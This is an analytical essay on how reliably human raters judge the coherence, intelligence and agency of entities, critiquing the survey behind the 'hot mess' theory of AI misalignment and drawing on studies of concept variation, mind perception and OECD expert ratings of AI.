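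Lack of evidence can explain much more of the disagreement. Raters who agree on what coherence means may still have to guess how coherent a sea anemone is. Their guesses should scatter without forming groups, and should vary most for the least familiar entities. They should vary less if the raters first read about the entities. Ignorance doesn't always lower agreement, though. If everyone misreads the actions of crows in the same way, as Sohl-Dickstein fears, the raters will agree on a wrong rating.

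Raters who guessed are likely to answer differently when asked again, but a changed answer doesn't prove that a rater was guessing. A word can be ambiguous even to one person, who may apply different criteria the second time. Verheyen, White and Égré (2019), in *Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies*, asked 60 students in two sessions whether each of 132 items belonged to a category, such as whether chess is a sport. The students often contradicted themselves, and the researchers traced several of the contradictions to students who had used different criteria in the two sessions.

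Kendall's W cannot show whether raters disagree because they understand "coherence" differently or because they are guessing, since it reduces their overall agreement to one number. Correlations between pairs of raters can reveal groups who rate alike, but they are weak evidence with only six raters. The smallest group that Verheyen and Storms found had 52 members.

### Three questions in one

Sohl-Dickstein presented fit to a single utility function, consistent goals and the absence of self-undermining behaviour as three phrasings of one question.

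Survey methodologists advise against double-barrelled questions, which ask about more than one thing but allow only one answer. For example, "Are you satisfied with your pay and your working hours?" has no good answer for someone who earns a lot but works nights. Some people will answer about the pay, others will answer about the hours, and others will weigh both, and the researcher cannot tell which they did. Telling respondents that the parts mean the same thing doesn't fix this, and it may discourage someone who notices a difference from mentioning it.

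Two invented people show how much this can matter. Dana wants only to run a marathon, but every month she makes a training plan and abandons it. Eli plays the cello, keeps bees and coaches a chess team, and does all three well, although they are unrelated. A rater might score Dana and Eli out of ten as follows.

| | Single utility function | Consistent goals | No self-undermining |
|---|---|---|---|
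| Dana | 8 | 7 | 2 |
| Eli | 3 | 5 | 9 |

Both totals are 17, so a rater who weights the phrasings equally ranks Dana and Eli the same. A rater who cares most about the first phrasing ranks Dana higher, and one who cares most about the third ranks Eli higher. These two raters could agree on every score in the table and still rank Dana and Eli in opposite orders.

A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* makes the same objection to the survey. The commenter expects the first two phrasings to bring to mind an agent that wants something specific and well defined. The third describes an agent whose parts push in opposite directions, such as a person who keeps making and breaking the same commitment. By the first two phrasings, a thermostat is more coherent than Google. Intelligence lets an entity pursue more complicated and less related goals, so the commenter is not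 surprised that more intelligent entities would score lower.

Even the first two phrasings can differ in meaning. Someone with a consistent set of goals may have hundreds of them. Any behaviour fits some utility function if the function can be as contrived as one likes, because it can assign 1 to exactly what the entity did and 0 to everything else. The first phrasing therefore rules anything out only if the function must also be reasonably simple. A rater with a background in machine learning might notice this, while a colleague might take "single fixed utility function" to mean "one goal".

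The question also leaves open what counts as an entity's goal. The note telling raters to ignore training made sense for machine learning models, because the objective a model was trained on may not describe what it does afterwards. Raters had no such note for organisms or organisations. One rater could take an oak tree's goal to be growth and another reproduction. A company's goal could be profit, its official mission or whatever its managers want.

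In its blog post about the 2026 work on error-incoherence, which measures the variance in a model's errors, Anthropic describes incoherence as "unpredictable, self-undermining behavior that doesn't optimize for any consistent objective". This description again combines self-sabotage with the lack of a consistent goal, and it adds unpredictability.

### Further senses of the word

Some critics suspect that raters judged how simple an entity is to describe. Physicists can accurately describe a ball rolling downhill as minimising its potential energy, although the ball doesn't want anything. More intelligent entities usually respond to more features of their surroundings, so they take longer to describe. If raters equated coherence with simplicity, this alone could produce the survey's downward slope. The slope would then provide little evidence about whether an AI pursues a goal. A strong chess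 program, for example, has an obvious goal even though its individual moves are hard to predict.

Raters may also mean how well an entity's parts work together. A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* suggests "relative coherence" for how well an entity coordinates its parts compared with what small rearrangements could achieve, and "absolute coherence" for the ability to put many things together. An infant has only a few possible actions and directs most of them at food and sleep, so its relative coherence is high and its absolute coherence is low. An adult can do far more but also wastes more of that ability.

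The same commenter gives the example of someone who crams a mathematics textbook and can now solve the exercises but doesn't see how the theorems relate to anything else. In the commenter's view, this person has become more capable and less coherent. The commenter who analyzed the survey question replies that the new knowledge doesn't harm the old and is only less useful than it could be. An entity clearly undermines itself when its parts get in each other's way, but this is less clear when they only fail to help each other.

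Expected utility theory, the standard mathematical account of rational choice, has a much stricter sense of coherence. An agent's preferences between gambles have to satisfy four axioms:

- **Completeness:** for any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- **Continuity:** if B lies between A and C in preference, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
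- **Independence:** if the agent prefers A to B, it still does so when both come mixed with the same chance of some third option.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when there is a utility function $u$ such that the agent prefers whichever gamble has the higher expected utility. A gamble's expected utility is $\sum_i p_i u(x_i)$, where $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $x_i$.

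An agent with intransitive preferences can pay to swap C for B, B for A and A for C, and end up where it started with less money. This is a precise version of self-undermining behaviour. But the axioms don't require an agent to have few or simple goals. Eli satisfies them if he trades off bees, chess and the cello consistently. An AI with very complicated values could satisfy them too, even if raters looking for a single goal would rank it near the bottom for coherence.

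*notes on the hot mess theory of ai misalignment*, a commentary on the survey, adds that some raters may have judged coherence by whether an entity has distinct subpersonalities. Language models would rate poorly by this standard because they can play many characters. The commentary points out that some of those characters pursue goals more than others, and that a superintelligent agent with several personalities could still cause a catastrophe.

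### Hard cases

The table applies these senses to a few awkward cases to show how much they differ. The column for one goal covers the first two phrasings of the survey question. The entries are judgements, and some are open to dispute.

| Case | One goal | No self-undermining | Simple to describe | Relative coherence | Absolute coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | High | High | High | High | Low |
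| Rock | Unclear | High | High | Unclear | Low |
| Oak tree that ignores a lever for water | Low | High | High | High | Middling |
| Ants that circle on a misplaced trail | Unclear | Low | High | Low | Low |
| Google with fewer than ten employees | High | High | Middling | High | Middling |
| Google today | Low | Low | Low | Low | High |

The thermostat does well in every column but the last, partly because people expect so little of it. If it keeps heating a room while a window is open, most people will say that it cannot detect windows, but they will call the same behavior self-defeating in a person. The more an entity is able to do, the more of its failures look like incoherence rather than inability. This could also lower the ranks of intelligent entities.

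A rock never works against itself, but it also has no goals to work against. The post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* criticises the 2026 definition of incoherence, arguing that it would make a rock extremely coherent. One commenter replies that the paper is about highly capable systems, so odd results for objects that can do almost nothing are not a strong objection, and that it may even be correct to call rocks coherent and wind incoherent. This is a reasonable defence of the paper, but it helps the survey less, because the survey's trend among living creatures depends partly on where raters place the simplest ones.

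An oak tree ranks above a rat if coherence means simplicity, but below it if coherence means pursuing a goal. The oak is much easier to describe, whereas the rat changes its behaviour to get what it needs. A thirsty rat in a box with a lever that releases water may well learn to pull the lever, which a thirsty oak will not do. Someone could object that the oak has no means of pulling a lever, which again raises the question of whether a failure shows incoherence or inability.

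Ants follow scent trails, and a trail that loops back on itself can keep them walking in circles. The rule they follow is very simple. They succeed perfectly if their goal is to follow the trail, but fail completely if it is to bring food home. They are coordinated with one another, yet their relative coherence is low because a small change to the trail would help them a great deal.

The commenter who proposed relative and absolute coherence thinks Google was more coherent when it had fewer than ten employees, although it is more capable now. In the absolute sense, the present company is far more coherent, because it combines the work of so many people. A rater who believed, as Sohl-Dickstein suggests, that internal rules can unite many people behind one goal could reasonably rank large organisations among the most coherent entities.

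The table has no column for the axioms of expected utility because it is unclear whether any of the six cases satisfies them. A thermostat distinguishes only between temperatures. A rock fails completeness if it has no preferences, but if it counts as indifferent between all outcomes, it satisfies all four axioms trivially. The circling ants might have consistent preferences and a mistaken belief about where the trail leads. A small company that decides by majority vote can violate transitivity, because three people with transitive preferences can produce majorities for A over B, B over C and C over A. To apply the axioms, a rater would need to know how an entity chooses between gambles, which nobody knows in the case of an oak tree.

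Some of the senses conflict almost completely. A rater who judges coherence by simplicity might rank the entities, from most to least coherent, as the rock, the thermostat, the circling ants, the oak, the small company and the large one. A rater who judges by absolute coherence could defend the reverse order. Their rankings would correlate at −1, although both raters understand the entities and neither has made a mistake.

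### How far people differ on ordinary words

Coherence is an unusually vague word, but people also differ on words that seem to need no definition. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, tested this with 1,799 people in the United States. Half judged animals and half judged politicians. Each person received one target, such as a finch, and answered 36 questions about which of two others was more similar to it, such as a whale or a penguin. Every question came up twice so the researchers could measure how often people contradicted themselves.

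Participants gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases. Marti and colleagues report an average reliability between different people of only 50% (range 33% to 62%), and conclude that two people are as likely to disagree as to agree. This is hard to take literally, because if a proportion $p$ of people choose the first of two answers, two randomly chosen people agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$, which is never below one half. The 33% figure therefore cannot be a simple percentage of matching answers, and it may not be directly comparable with the 88%.

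The main analysis does not depend on the 50% figure. Marti and colleagues grouped participants by their whole pattern of answers. They added a group only if it explained the answers sufficiently better, and they allowed for as much inconsistency as the repeated questions revealed. They found 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. The chance that two random people belonged to the same group was 14% to 70% for animals and 13% to 33% for politicians.

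In a second experiment, 1,000 other people answered yes-or-no questions such as "Is a finch smart?" about 105 features. Their answers gave similar numbers of groups, 6 to 11 for animals and 6 to 16 for politicians. Most people agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they disagreed about whether seals are graceful.

These numbers probably don't count different ideas of a finch, because two people with the same idea could still disagree about which respects matter when comparing a finch with a whale and a penguin. Marti and colleagues acknowledge that similarity judgements depend on the respects people choose, and that participants may have disagreed about what a feature word such as "interesting" means. This distinction matters little for the coherence survey. Its raters also had to choose the respects in which to compare a crow with a corporation, and different choices lead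 to different rankings whatever the reason for them.

The participants were also bad at noticing how much they differed. On every question, they estimated how many people out of 100 would agree with them. They typically guessed about two-thirds at most levels of actual agreement, even for answers that almost nobody else gave. Raters who make the same mistake will not warn a researcher that a question has several meanings, because they assume most people understand it as they do.

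According to *Centroid analysis*, a study by Johns of text from 500 Reddit users also found that word meanings differ between individuals, and within the same individual across topics. *Mind Melds* argues that people still need some agreement about meaning to talk to each other, and that verbal labels bring their concepts closer together. For example, people who sort colours by a shared set of names should produce more similar arrangements than people who don't rely on the names.

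People seem to agree less about abstract words than about concrete ones. *Brain Signatures of Embodied Semantics and Language* reports that people agree more about the properties of words like "dog" and "pizza" than of words like "intelligence" and "justice". The survey's raters did agree about intelligence, which is a little surprising, so a word's abstractness cannot be the whole explanation for low agreement.

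Verheyen and Storms found that groups with different criteria for sports and fish still ordered the items similarly, with correlations between groups of 0.73 to 0.91. These are estimates for whole groups and contain less noise than individual rankings would. Intelligence may work the same way. One rater may think of learning and another of solving problems, but both will put a human above an ant. For coherence, however, the choice of criterion can reverse the order. Ambiguity greatly reduces agreement between raters only when the different senses order the entities on the list differently.

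### Whether the raters tracked one property

The commenter who compared the two sizes of Google nevertheless thinks the survey's raters were judging something meaningful, and probably agrees with most of their judgements. The commenter takes coherence to mean roughly how well an entity coordinates its parts. This fits the third phrasing of the question and Sohl-Dickstein's phrase "hot mess". It also explains why more intelligent entities ranked lower, since an entity with more abilities has more to coordinate, and it does so without assuming that the raters were confused.

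The averaged results give this view some support. If the six raters had used unrelated concepts, their rankings would mostly have cancelled out and a clear trend would have been unlikely. Sohl-Dickstein found a trend larger than the error bars, so the raters' concepts probably had something in common, though it didn't have to be orchestration. In the table of hard cases, simplicity and relative coherence give similar results for the thermostat, the oak and both versions of Google, and differ clearly only for the circling ants. A survey without many cases like the ants cannot show which of the two the raters had in mind.

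The disagreement among the raters is harder to reconcile with this defence. If all six had the same property in mind, they must have disagreed because they lacked evidence about the entities. This is quite plausible, because to judge relative coherence, a rater has to know how well an entity's parts work together and how much better they could work after small changes. Few people know either about a sea anemone or a foreign charity. But then the raters cannot all have been right about most of the entities, because they ranked them very differently. Their average ranking might still be roughly right if their errors were independent.

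The commenter later accepted that the survey mixes several notions, and that the list of questions about orchestration might have added more. The findings on ordinary categories in *A Mixture Approach to Vagueness and Ambiguity* suggest a position in between. In a second study, Verheyen and Storms compared each group's ordering of the items with the items' features. The groups in a category always shared the feature dimension that accounted for the most variation, but differed on other dimensions. The coherence raters may similarly have shared a core idea and added different criteria. *Consensus Paper*, which reviews research on abstract concepts, criticises the habit of assuming that such individual differences cancel out in averages, because this prevents researchers from studying them.

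Even if orchestration is what raters mean by coherence, that is little reason to worry less about AI risk, and the commenter who proposed this interpretation agrees. A nematode may be better orchestrated than a human, and a human better orchestrated than the first AI system substantially smarter than people. But a young civilisation of orcas would still be in more danger from the human than from the nematode, and in the most danger from the AI.

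Sohl-Dickstein has suggested giving different raters different definitions of coherence to see how its relationship with intelligence changes, which could help settle the question. If the original raters had orchestration in mind, people given only that definition should reproduce the downward slope. They should also agree with each other more than the original six did, unless lack of evidence was the main cause of the disagreement. If the slope appears only for people who rate simplicity, the survey measured how hard intelligent entities are to describe.

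## Ratings of intelligence and agency

The raters in the 2023 survey disagreed about coherence but agreed about intelligence, which has no accepted definition either. Perhaps people share a concept of intelligence that they can apply without a definition, just as they can tell tall people from short people without deciding where tallness begins. Or perhaps they share a stereotype like the ladder of nature, on which European scholars used to place plants at the bottom, humans at the top, and insects, fish, birds and other mammals in between. Someone who remembers this ladder can rank a long list of creatures without thinking about what any of them can do.

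A coefficient of agreement cannot distinguish these explanations, because a shared stereotype raises it as much as a shared concept does. The rankings would also be similar, since a human ranks above an ant either way. They should differ mainly for animals such as crows and octopuses, which solve difficult puzzles but are not close relatives of ours, and for things with no place on the ladder. The fictional characters in the 2023 survey had no obvious place on it, and the intelligence raters disagreed about them. AI models have no place on it either, but machine learning researchers know which models are newer and larger and can rank them that way instead.

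### Animals and the ladder of nature

People agree fairly well about how similar an animal is to a human. In *Judging Others by Your Own Standards*, a study of primate faces, 60 people rated the primates for human-likeness on a seven-point scale. The intraclass correlation was 0.553 for a single rater and 0.986 for the average of all 60. The researchers then removed the great apes and gibbons, in case these easy cases had created the agreement, but the values only fell to 0.5 and 0.983. If raters answer a question about intelligence by judging human-likeness, they can therefore agree moderately well without considering intelligence at all. (The study calls the agreement "exceptionally high", which fits the average of 60 people better than it fits any two of them.)

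Raters could also rely on how much they like an animal or how well they know it. For *Animal Images Database*, people rated 120 pictures of animals. On average, they rated mammals the most positive, most familiar and cutest, and arachnids the most negative. These group means show that affection and familiarity favour mammals, as the ladder does, but they don't show how often two people agreed about a particular animal.

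*Man's best friends* comes closer to a question about intelligence. Participants rated how far each of 12 kinds of animal is able "to think to some extent, to solve problems and make decisions", among other things. This item combines three questions. Participants rated all 12 animals on one question before moving on to the next, which helped them compare the animals but may also have encouraged them to rank them. The study relates these beliefs to attitudes towards the use of animals, which is a different question from whether two people would rank the animals alike.

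The pattern also appears among people with experience of animals. *A Global Survey on the Perception of Conservationists Regarding Animal Consciousness* collected answers from 87 biologists, vets, keepers and others of 30 nationalities, and mammals had the highest average scores for consciousness. For reasoning, the average across all species was near 3 ("neither agree nor disagree"). Most respondents may have been undecided, or some may have been confident and others sceptical. Because each person answered about a single species, the average could also reflect real differences between animals.

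The answers in *Students' Conceptions of Animal Emotions and Cognitive Abilities in Karamoja (Uganda)* fit the ladder poorly. For each of six kinds of domestic animal, between 77% and 83% of students thought it could feel anger, with no significant difference between the kinds. About 84% attributed happiness to chickens and only 75% to dogs, although a ladder would put chickens below dogs. These questions were about emotions, and people might still rank the same animals by intelligence in the usual order. Students also agreed with each other less often than these percentages suggest. If 80% say yes, two students picked at random give the same answer only 68% of the time.

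I suspect that the shared concept and the stereotype both contribute. The ladder may be roughly right, since mammals can generally solve a wider range of problems than insects. Raters who rely on it would then be right about most animals and wrong about the exceptions. But the ladder is less useful for comparing an AI model with a crow, because neither is among the cases where it works best.

### What researchers mean by intelligence

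If people share a concept of intelligence, those who study it should be able to say what it involves. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of researchers in language processing, machine learning, neuroscience, philosophy and other fields, which received 303 complete responses between November 2024 and January 2025. Using a list of criteria developed from an existing collection of 72 definitions, respondents said which ones mattered for their own use of the word and which ones current language models lack.

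The last column of the table is again $p^2+(1-p)^2$, the probability that two randomly chosen respondents agree, where $p$ is the share who selected the criterion. The survey does not report this probability.

| Criterion | Matters for intelligence | Lacking in language models | Two researchers agree that it does or doesn't matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 86% | 54% | 76% |
| Adaptability | 83% | 55% | 72% |
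| Reasoning | 83% | 59% | 72% |
| Knowledge acquisition | 79% | 44% | 67% |
| Problem solving | 74% | 32% | 62% |
| Planning | 70% | 58% | 58% |
| Perception | 63% | 47% | 53% |
| Goal achievement | 55% | 32% | 51% |
| Interaction with an environment | 45% | 43% | 51% |
| Embodiment | 23% | 53% | 65% |

Højer and colleagues conclude that there is a high degree of consensus about generalisation, adaptability and reasoning. That is fair for those three criteria, but individual researchers agree much less about the full list of ten. On average, two researchers agree on whether to select a criterion about 62% of the time. Respondents selected 66% of the criteria overall, so they would agree 55% of the time by chance, and Fleiss' kappa is only about 0.16. This slightly understates agreement, because kappa also counts it as disagreement when one person selects nine criteria and another selects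 only the three most important.

The survey reports no coefficient of agreement between individuals. Part of its evidence for consensus is that researchers in different fields, occupations and career stages selected the criteria at similar rates, with two exceptions among the career stages. But similar rates across groups do not show that individuals agree. If 45% of linguists and 45% of neuroscientists say that interaction with an environment matters, the two fields have the same rate even though each is almost evenly divided.

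Of the respondents, 29% agreed that current language models are intelligent, and 40% expected future systems based on similar technology to be. About 56% of students considered the current models intelligent, while about 77% of senior researchers did not. These answers are nearly two years old, so they may not reflect what researchers think of today's models.

Respondents also selected which living and artificial things they considered intelligent. Almost everyone selected humans, and every living thing except amoebas received more votes than any artificial system. Language models came between ants and amoebas. Because the researchers only answered yes or no, this order does not show how intelligent they think each entity is. The order is still strange if they were applying their own leading criteria, since it isn't obvious that an ant reasons or generalises better than a language model.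 It would be easier to explain if respondents assumed living things are more intelligent than machines, although some may have been thinking of how well ants adapt to their surroundings.

Raters with different criteria can still agree that a dog is more intelligent than an ant, but language models have some of the abilities on the list and lack others. They know a great deal but have no body, and the respondents were divided about whether they can reason. Agreement about the intelligence of animals is therefore weak evidence that the same raters would agree about an AI model.

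Even when raters agree, a researcher must compare their ratings with something else, such as test results, to show that the ratings are valid. This comparison is hard to make for intelligence in general, and 62% of the respondents did not believe that any adequate test exists. It is much easier to make when raters judge whether AI can answer particular questions.

### Experts who rated AI on exam questions

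*AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2* (2023) compares three OECD studies in which computer scientists judged whether AI could pass tests written for people. In 2016, 11 experts met for two days to rate AI on literacy and numeracy questions from the OECD's adult skills survey. An online survey in December 2021 collected another 11 ratings, and four specialists in mathematical reasoning rated the numeracy questions again in September 2022. In the third study, 12 experts from the earlier work and 33 new ones rated AI on science questions for 15-year-olds. The OECD had contacted 189 people to recruit the new experts.

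The experts thought AI could answer 55% of the literacy questions in 2016 and 80% in 2021, which fits the progress in language models over those years. In numeracy, however, the ratings fell. The share of the hardest questions that a majority considered solvable dropped by 35 percentage points, although nobody believed that AI had become worse at arithmetic. Five of the 11 experts had rated AI negatively on almost every question and four had rated it mostly positively, so a single vote often decided the majority.

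The two camps had understood the task differently. Experts who imagined a separate system for each type of question, such as one that reads tables, tended to be optimistic. Those who imagined one general system that could handle the whole test and similar questions outside it tended to be pessimistic. In discussion, they agreed that narrow systems are easier to build than general ones. The OECD describes this as qualitative agreement with quantitative disagreement. The question was ambiguous in Verheyen and Storms's terms, and the experts split into groups, as their account predicts for ambiguity.

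The OECD studies are unusual among these in reporting how much individual raters differed. The standard deviation of the experts' average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 35.1 for numeracy in 2021 and between 14.5 and 17.3 for literacy and science. This mainly measures how much the experts differed in overall generosity, not whether they agreed about which questions are hardest for AI.

In 2016 the experts could answer "Yes", "Maybe" or "No", but some used "Maybe" when they didn't know while others used it for a hesitant yes. The OECD replaced these options with a confidence scale of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, plus "Don't know". To compare the two years, however, it merged 25% with "No" and 75% with "Yes", omitted the "Maybe" answers and excluded questions without a majority. This makes the result easier to read but hides much of the hesitation that the new scale recorded.

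In most of the assessments, at least a fifth of the experts gave uncertain ratings on between 39% and 54% of the questions. For numeracy in 2021, the share of such questions was only 18%. The experts were therefore most certain in the assessment where they disagreed most. Raters can be confident without being reliable, so a study that only asks people how sure they are could miss a serious misunderstanding about the question.

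The OECD changed its instructions before the 2022 ratings. It gave the experts a description of what each test measures and nine sample questions, and asked them to outline one approach to the whole test before rating that approach's success on each question. It also dropped the imagined system's $1 million budget, which experts considered too small, and told them to assume the scale of a major commercial project. The standard deviation for numeracy fell from 35.1 to 24.0. The second group of raters was also smaller and more specialised, so it is hard to say how much of this improvement came from the instructions.

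With clearer instructions, the four specialists understood the scope of the task in the same way, but it emerged that they assumed different time frames. The most optimistic ones argued that a year of engineering would be enough. The most pessimistic one rated the systems that existed that day, though he agreed that AI would probably be able to pass within a year. This ambiguity arose even though "Can AI answer this question?" is far more concrete than "How coherent is this entity?"

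The science ratings can also be checked for validity, because researchers gave 16 of the same questions to GPT-3.5, the language model behind the first version of ChatGPT. It answered 12 correctly. If an average confidence above 50% counts as a prediction of success, the experts were right about 13 of the 16. The OECD takes this as evidence that experts can judge the state of the art correctly, although predicting success on every question would have given 12 correct predictions. Cohen's kappa between the experts' predictions and the model's results is about 0.45, which is better than chance but imprecise with so few questions. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the experts, because they were rating a system adapted to the test and GPT-3.5 was not.

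The OECD decided that larger groups of experts were not worth the cost and that ratings should be only part of its evidence. In 2025 it introduced nine AI Capability Indicators, each with five described levels. A core group of 30 experts helped to develop them and 25 researchers reviewed them. The ratings are based on tests, competitions and other evidence where these exist, and on expert judgement where they don't. The OECD also drafted an indicator of consciousness but left it out of the release. Each published indicator shows only one current level for AI, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed. A paper from the OECD (2026) maps the levels to occupations to estimate how exposed each job is to AI.

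### Two dimensions of mind

There is no test of agency that an AI could take. In psychology, agency usually means the capacity to plan and act. The most influential ratings of it come from *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007), which examined whether people see minds on a single scale, from less mind to more, or on several.

The study used 13 characters. Seven were living humans: a fetus, a baby, a five-year-old girl, a woman, a man, a man in a persistent vegetative state and the respondent. The others were a frog, a dog, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, God and Kismet, a robot with a face and simple social behaviour. Each online survey covered one of 18 mental capacities, such as pain, hunger, memory or planning, or one of six personal judgements, such as which character the respondent liked more.

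Respondents compared the characters in pairs, with $13 \times 12/2 = 78$ possible pairs. Someone who had chosen the survey on pain, for example, might rate whether the girl or the chimpanzee was more capable of feeling pain, on a five-point scale from "much more" for one to "much more" for the other. Paired comparisons prevent a generous rater from giving every character a high score. The 2,040 respondents completed 2,399 surveys, or about 100 for each capacity or judgement.

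Gray and colleagues then averaged each character's ratings over everyone who took the same survey. This produced a table of 13 characters by 18 capacities, from which they calculated how strongly each pair of capacities was correlated across the characters. Principal component analysis is a method for finding a few underlying dimensions that can reproduce such correlations. Each dimension has an eigenvalue, which is divided by the number of capacities to give the dimension's share of the variance. The first dimension had an eigenvalue of 15.85, so its share was 15.85/18, or 88%. The second had an eigenvalue of 1.46 and a share of 8%.

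They rotated these dimensions so that each capacity depended as much as possible on only one of them, and named them Experience and Agency. Experience included hunger, fear, pain and pleasure. Agency included self-control, morality, memory and planning. People thought God had a lot of Agency but little Experience, while Kismet had moderate Agency and almost no Experience.

The two dimensions were related to different moral judgements. Raters thought characters with more Agency deserved more punishment for causing a death (a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.22 for Experience). They were more reluctant to harm characters with more Experience (0.85, compared with 0.26 for Agency). A single scale of mind could not produce both results, so this is good evidence that the distinction is useful for describing the average view.

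Neither the article nor its supplement reports how far individual respondents agreed. The supplement does compare group averages, such as those of men and women or Democrats and Republicans. Of 234 comparisons, 23 were statistically significant, when about 12 would be expected by chance at the usual threshold. Republicans, for example, attributed more Agency to the fetus and God than Democrats did, and less to the robot and the chimpanzee. After each survey, the website showed respondents how their ranking of the characters compared with the average, so Gray and colleagues had the data to calculate individual agreement.

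### The dispute over the number of dimensions

Weisman, Dweck and Markman argued in 2017 that the conclusion about two dimensions was premature. Participants in the original study compared characters on one capacity at a time, so they did not have to consider which capacities belong together. Weisman and her colleagues ran four studies with up to 40 capacities and consistently found three groups, according to the abstract, which Bownds (2017) reproduces on his blog. The groups were mostly about sensations such as hunger ("body"), emotions and morality ("heart"), and perception, memory and reasoning ("mind"). Agency did not appear as a separate dimension.

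Malle (2019), in *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?*, found problems in the original numbers too. A loading shows how strongly a capacity is related to a dimension, and many capacities had similar loadings on Experience and Agency. Consciousness, for example, had loadings of 0.71 on Experience and 0.69 on Agency. The capacities with the highest loadings on Agency were a mixed group that included memory and the ability to recognise emotions, which are not obviously forms of agency.

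Malle gave people more capacities to rate. In his first study, 148 students each rated one of 16 agents, including a city council and a large company, on 28 capacities. He found three dimensions, which he called Affect, Moral and Mental Regulation, and Reality Interaction. Affect resembles Experience. Agency split into the other two, with planning, choosing and moral values in Moral and Mental Regulation, and perceiving, knowing, remembering and communicating in Reality Interaction. A second study with 415 participants and 54 capacities produced similar results.

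The number of dimensions also depends on the rule for counting them. One common rule keeps every dimension with an eigenvalue above 1, but random data also produces some of those. Malle preferred parallel analysis, which shuffles the data hundreds of times and keeps only the dimensions with larger eigenvalues than those from the shuffled data. When participants said which capacities they would like a robot to have, the eigenvalue rule gave eight dimensions, a visual rule gave six and parallel analysis gave three. Malle could not interpret the three-dimension solution, so he chose five dimensions.

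*Beliefs About the Development of Mental Life* later found four factors in how adults in the United States judged infants and children of different ages. Two of them, bodily sensation and cognition, resembled a familiar distinction, but the other two, social connection and negative affect, had no clear precedent.

These results don't necessarily conflict, since people may distinguish more capacities when the characters and questions give them a reason to. But the dispute makes "agency" a risky word to use in a questionnaire. A language model communicates and retains information but may have no moral values of its own, so it could score high on one of Malle's two kinds of agency and low on the other. Raters who are given only the word have to choose between the two kinds or compromise.

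The dispute also does not address whether individual raters agree. Malle improved on the 2007 study by analysing individual answers instead of averages, and his three dimensions accounted for about 67% of the variance in his first study. The two dimensions in the 2007 study accounted for 96%, but only after averaging had removed most of the differences between people. Neither percentage measures whether two people gave the same agent similar ratings. Malle reports that the items on his final scales are consistent with one another. This means that someone who thinks a robot can feel pain also tends to think it can feel stress, but another person might consistently deny both.

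### Ratings of language models

Studies of AI have mostly adopted the two original dimensions. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) reviews this work and concludes that people attribute some mind to AI systems, but more agency than experience. In one of the studies it covers, people rated ChatGPT higher on agency than on experience, and both ratings increased after they saw its responses to three brief prompts. So differences in how much people have used a chatbot probably contribute to disagreement between raters.

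Average ratings for robots vary considerably between studies. In a 2007 study, people rated Kismet's agency between that of a chimpanzee and a five-year-old girl. In another study in the review, people rated machines ranging from a Roomba vacuum cleaner to the humanlike robot Sophia, and placed all of them below a frog. The robots and methods differed, so both studies may be right about their own participants. But anyone claiming that people see robots as moderately agentic needs to specify which robots and what they are being compared with.

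*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a survey by Colombatto and Fleming in which most people in a representative US sample attributed at least some conscious experience to ChatGPT, while a minority attributed none. People who used ChatGPT more often attributed more experience to it, so part of the variation between answers depends on the rater and not on ChatGPT.

Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, 2026) studied more than 2,000 interactions between people and language models. They identified warmth, competence and empathy as the main dimensions behind people's tendency to treat the models as humanlike and to trust them. This finding concerns which impressions go together across interactions, so two people could both trust a model more when it seems warm and still disagree about whether a particular model is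 warm.

The same person's ratings may differ between methods. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) notes that direct questions about whether a machine has a mind often give different results from indirect tests. In one such test, people hear that an object was moved while a character was away, and predict where the character will look for it. Someone might predict that a robot will look in the old place, as if it had a false belief, and then deny that it has any beliefs. It is unclear which answer a researcher should count as that person's rating.

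### Why stable averages do not show agreement

Suppose that 60% of people rate a dog's agency as 4 out of 10 and a language model's as 8, while the other 40% give the dog 5 and the language model 3. Such a split is plausible. The averages are 4.4 for the dog and 6.0 for the language model. Large random samples contain roughly the same mixture of opinions, so with 200 raters the language model will have the higher average almost every time. A researcher could repeat the study in five countries with the same mixture and get the same order, even though 40% of people in each country would rate the dog higher.

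In the numeracy ratings, the 11 experts in 2021 and the four specialists in 2022 produced similar overall results, although members of both groups disagreed widely among themselves. Someone who saw only the overall results might conclude that the second panel had confirmed the first.

A company that wants to know how the public will react to a new robot can use the average rating, or better, the proportion of raters on each side, without deciding which side is right. The average is harder to interpret when a researcher wants to learn about the robot itself. In the example, the average of 6.0 does not match any rater's opinion of the language model, and if the two groups mean different things by agency, it does not estimate any single property.

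Relations between averages have the same limitation. In the 2007 study, mostly different people rated pain and planning, so the two dimensions describe how the averages are related, not necessarily how any individual thinks. In the 2023 survey, each rater ranked entities on only one property, so no rater said that more intelligent entities are less coherent.

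## Ratings of coherence in text written by AI

Most data on the reliability of coherence ratings come from machine-written text, because researchers have asked people to rate the coherence of such text far more often than that of whole agents. A text is coherent if its sentences fit together and come in a sensible order. For example, this text is coherent: "The bridge closed in May. Engineers had found cracks in it. It should reopen next year." Replacing the middle sentence with "Penguins cannot fly" would make the text incoherent, even though every sentence would still be grammatical.

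The coherence of a text is a different property from the coherence of an agent's goals. A language model can write a well-organised essay in favour of a new airport and, when someone asks again, an equally well-organised essay against it. Each essay is coherent, but together they are poor evidence of a consistent goal. Conversely, a person who has kept the same goal for decades may write about it incoherently.

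The coherence of a text should be easier to rate than the coherence of a corporation, because raters can read the whole text but can't see everything a corporation does. Lack of evidence therefore explains much less of the disagreement about a summary. If people struggled to agree about the coherence of a paragraph, agreement about the coherence of a charity would be surprising.

### Human raters

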